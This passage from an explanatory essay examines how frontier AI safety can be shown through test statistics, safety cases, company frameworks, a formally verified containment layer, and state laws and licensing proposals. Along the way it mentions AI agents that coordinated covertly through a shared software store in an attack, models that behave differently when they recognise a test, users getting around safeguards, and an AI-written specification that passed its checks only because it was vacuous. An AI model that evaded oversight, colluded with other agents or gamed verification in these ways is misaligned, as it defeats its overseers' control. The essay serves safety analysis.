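Suppose a model completes 10,000 evaluation runs without a dangerous act. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03%, or about one run in 3,300. If customers gave it a million similar tasks a day, these results would be compatible with as many as 300 dangerous acts a day.

The three million trials without a failure needed to support a limit of one in a million were impractical for warheads, but they may be affordable for software, because a test doesn't destroy the model. They would cost $300,000 at ten cents a run, or $150 million at $50 a run, which is roughly what GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest network break-in cost.

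The larger problem is that the runs may not resemble real use. If the 10,000 runs are 100 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and whether the model fails depends mainly on the situation, the evidence is closer to 100 trials than 10,000. The bound for a new situation is then about 3%. Users also search for failures rather than trying inputs at random. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but Dalrymple and colleagues recount that people found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A model that recognizes a test may also behave differently outside it.

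Even Dalrymple and colleagues slightly overstate what testing can show. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that fails once every million miles on average would still cover a million miles without failing about 37% of the time, so such a record is not strong evidence for a lower rate. They add that the inference could fail if human drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars.

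### Safety cases

A developer with neither a proof nor a reliable probability can still make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Britain introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares AI safety cases with established practice and finds important parts missing. One published example cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the two. Suppose the evidence is that the model failed 50 hacking tasks. The argument would have to show that any model capable of a novel attack would have passed at least one of them, and that this model was really trying.

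Feakins and colleagues also object that AI safety cases tend to start when the model is finished. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, not just because test flights went well. A full safety case for a model would begin by identifying hazards and setting an acceptable level of risk. It would record how those hazards affected early choices, such as whether to train the model on material about dangerous weapons, and it would continue until the company retired the model. Without that process, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that only approves a decision someone has already made.

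Developers could fix much of this by keeping better records from the start. Even then, a developer who removes weapons material from the training data would know much less about what the model would infer without it than Sandia's engineers knew, from experiments, about how a choice of plastic or switch would affect a warhead in a fire.

Many safety cases have also relied on showing that a model can't do something dangerous. That argument stops working as models improve, and OpenAI could no longer rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra. Once a model has the ability, its developer has to argue that the model won't use it or that something will stop it, and both are harder to show.

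Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the July attack, has criticized safety cases for their effect on people's thinking and would rather developers focused on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence throughout development. Touzet and colleagues say safety cases are limited because they don't try to map every route to harm or estimate how likely each one is. They want developers to do this separately and use the results in the safety case.

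### Do the companies fall short of mature industries?

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer in a MIRI series, reviews the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating it. The frameworks also made too little allowance for tests that miss a dangerous ability, or for dangers that nobody had thought of. Anthropic had removed an earlier commitment to plan its finances around a possible pause. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed further development of models still rated "high" risk after safeguards.

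Some of these documents are now out of date, but in 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still found that companies tended to judge each risk separately in their frameworks, with little or no explanation of how to decide whether the total risk was acceptable.

*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former ExxonMobil engineer, argues that mature industries don't begin an operation until they can show that it is safe enough. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided to leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. In a 2023 survey, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10%. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a huge investment in alignment research by another factor of 10. Together, these would at best reduce a 5%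 risk to 50 in a million, about 17 times Compton's limit. The engineer concedes that the comparison covers the whole field, not one project in one year, and leaves out AI's benefits.

One reply is that AI is a young field. Collman and colleagues agree that a new industry usually needs decades of trial and error to manage risk well, and that cars were mass-produced for more than 50 years before the three-point seat belt. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas the modern rate is below 0.4% per decade. Engineers could learn from those collapses because each did limited damage, but Collman and colleagues think an AI disaster might leave nobody to learn from it.

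Another reply is that companies can release a model in stages and correct small failures before they become large ones. This works well for failures that are frequent and visible. If a model makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a trial of 100,000 tasks should reveal about ten examples. But the same trial would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million tasks, or one that occurs only when the model has more power. Staged release also doesn't address use inside the company, where Ziosi and colleagues say the most advanced systems often run first, and where the July attack began.

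Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numbers, even if some are guesses. The history of nuclear weapons only partly supports this demand. Walske set numerical limits, but Sandia's safety department kept probabilities out of its analyses and relied on physical arguments that sceptics could attack. A company that declines to publish a number could offer the same kind of argument, but it would need to understand its model about as well as Sandia understood a strong link.

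### A strict guarantee for a small part

Touzet and colleagues found that five fields, including nuclear power and aviation, each combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. They think firm guarantees are difficult for AI models because the models are opaque. One way around this is to guarantee a smaller component between the model and the world.

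Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, did this for PocketFlow, a small program that turns a model's output into actions, such as opening a file. Their rules allow an agent to read files only in its assigned folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps. To prove that the program enforces these rules, they replaced the model with a procedure that can return any action at all. They then showed that

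Π(s, a, e, s′) holds for every action a

where s and s′ are the program's states before and after the action, e is the effect on the outside world, and Π is the policy. If the program refuses an action, e is simply "no effect". Because the proof covers every action that the model could request, it doesn't matter how clever or hostile the model is.

The guarantee depends on the policy, and it holds only if every effect passes through the program. As with seL4, the proof does not cover flaws in the operating system or hardware. The approved list also has to be narrow. If it includes a tool that can run any command, the agent can do almost anything without breaking the rules, and many customers want agents with that freedom.

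Moon and Varshney also found a weakness in how they produced the proofs. AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, and normally couldn't see PocketFlow's code when choosing the safety property. In a comparison where the AI could see the code, it detected that a template didn't fit the program and left one of the template's fields empty, so the rule about that field was true only because it had nothing to apply to. The specification still passed all three quality checks and the final proof.

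A permission layer like this might not have stopped the July attack. OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared software store that they had some legitimate reason to use. If the people who wrote the policy had allowed access to the store without noticing that it could carry messages, the agents could still have organized even with the layer enforcing the policy perfectly.

The layer also can't evaluate content. It can limit whom an agent emails, but it can't detect whether the email is a lie. If a model writes code that an engineer later runs on another machine, the code's effects happen outside the layer.

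Hardware can support guarantees of the same kind. A bandwidth limit holds whatever the software does, and a switch that cuts a data centre's power would too. Moon and Varshney compare such fail-safes to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop by gravity if operators lose active control. A power switch would not stop copies running elsewhere or undo what the model had already done, and someone would have to know when to use it. Engineers could make the computers stop unless a person renewed permission every hour, but that person would keep renewing it if they had noticed nothing wrong.

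### Who can refuse a model

The US Federal Aviation Administration decides how often catastrophic aircraft failures are acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with frontier AI, where companies apply their own thresholds. The company that paid to train a model therefore usually decides whether the evidence is good enough to release it.

State laws mainly require companies to disclose what they do. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) summarizes the rules in New York and California. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million,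 which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, which no other state required when the governor signed the law (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). An auditor could find out whether a company follows its own framework. But none of these requirements makes a company get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, as a nuclear plant operator must before starting a reactor.

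On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to a licence. They want AI companies to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as the Drell panel wanted for warheads. The companies would also have to agree on what counts as adequate, which is as hard as the problems of proof, measurement and argument already described.

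OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower scores. A model that always gives the correct next token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. In Koessler and colleagues' terms, a limit on perplexity is a limit on capability rather than on risk.

Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game (Anthropic, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, December 2026). He also expects it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company that disliked the limits could also decline to join, unless governments made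 them binding.
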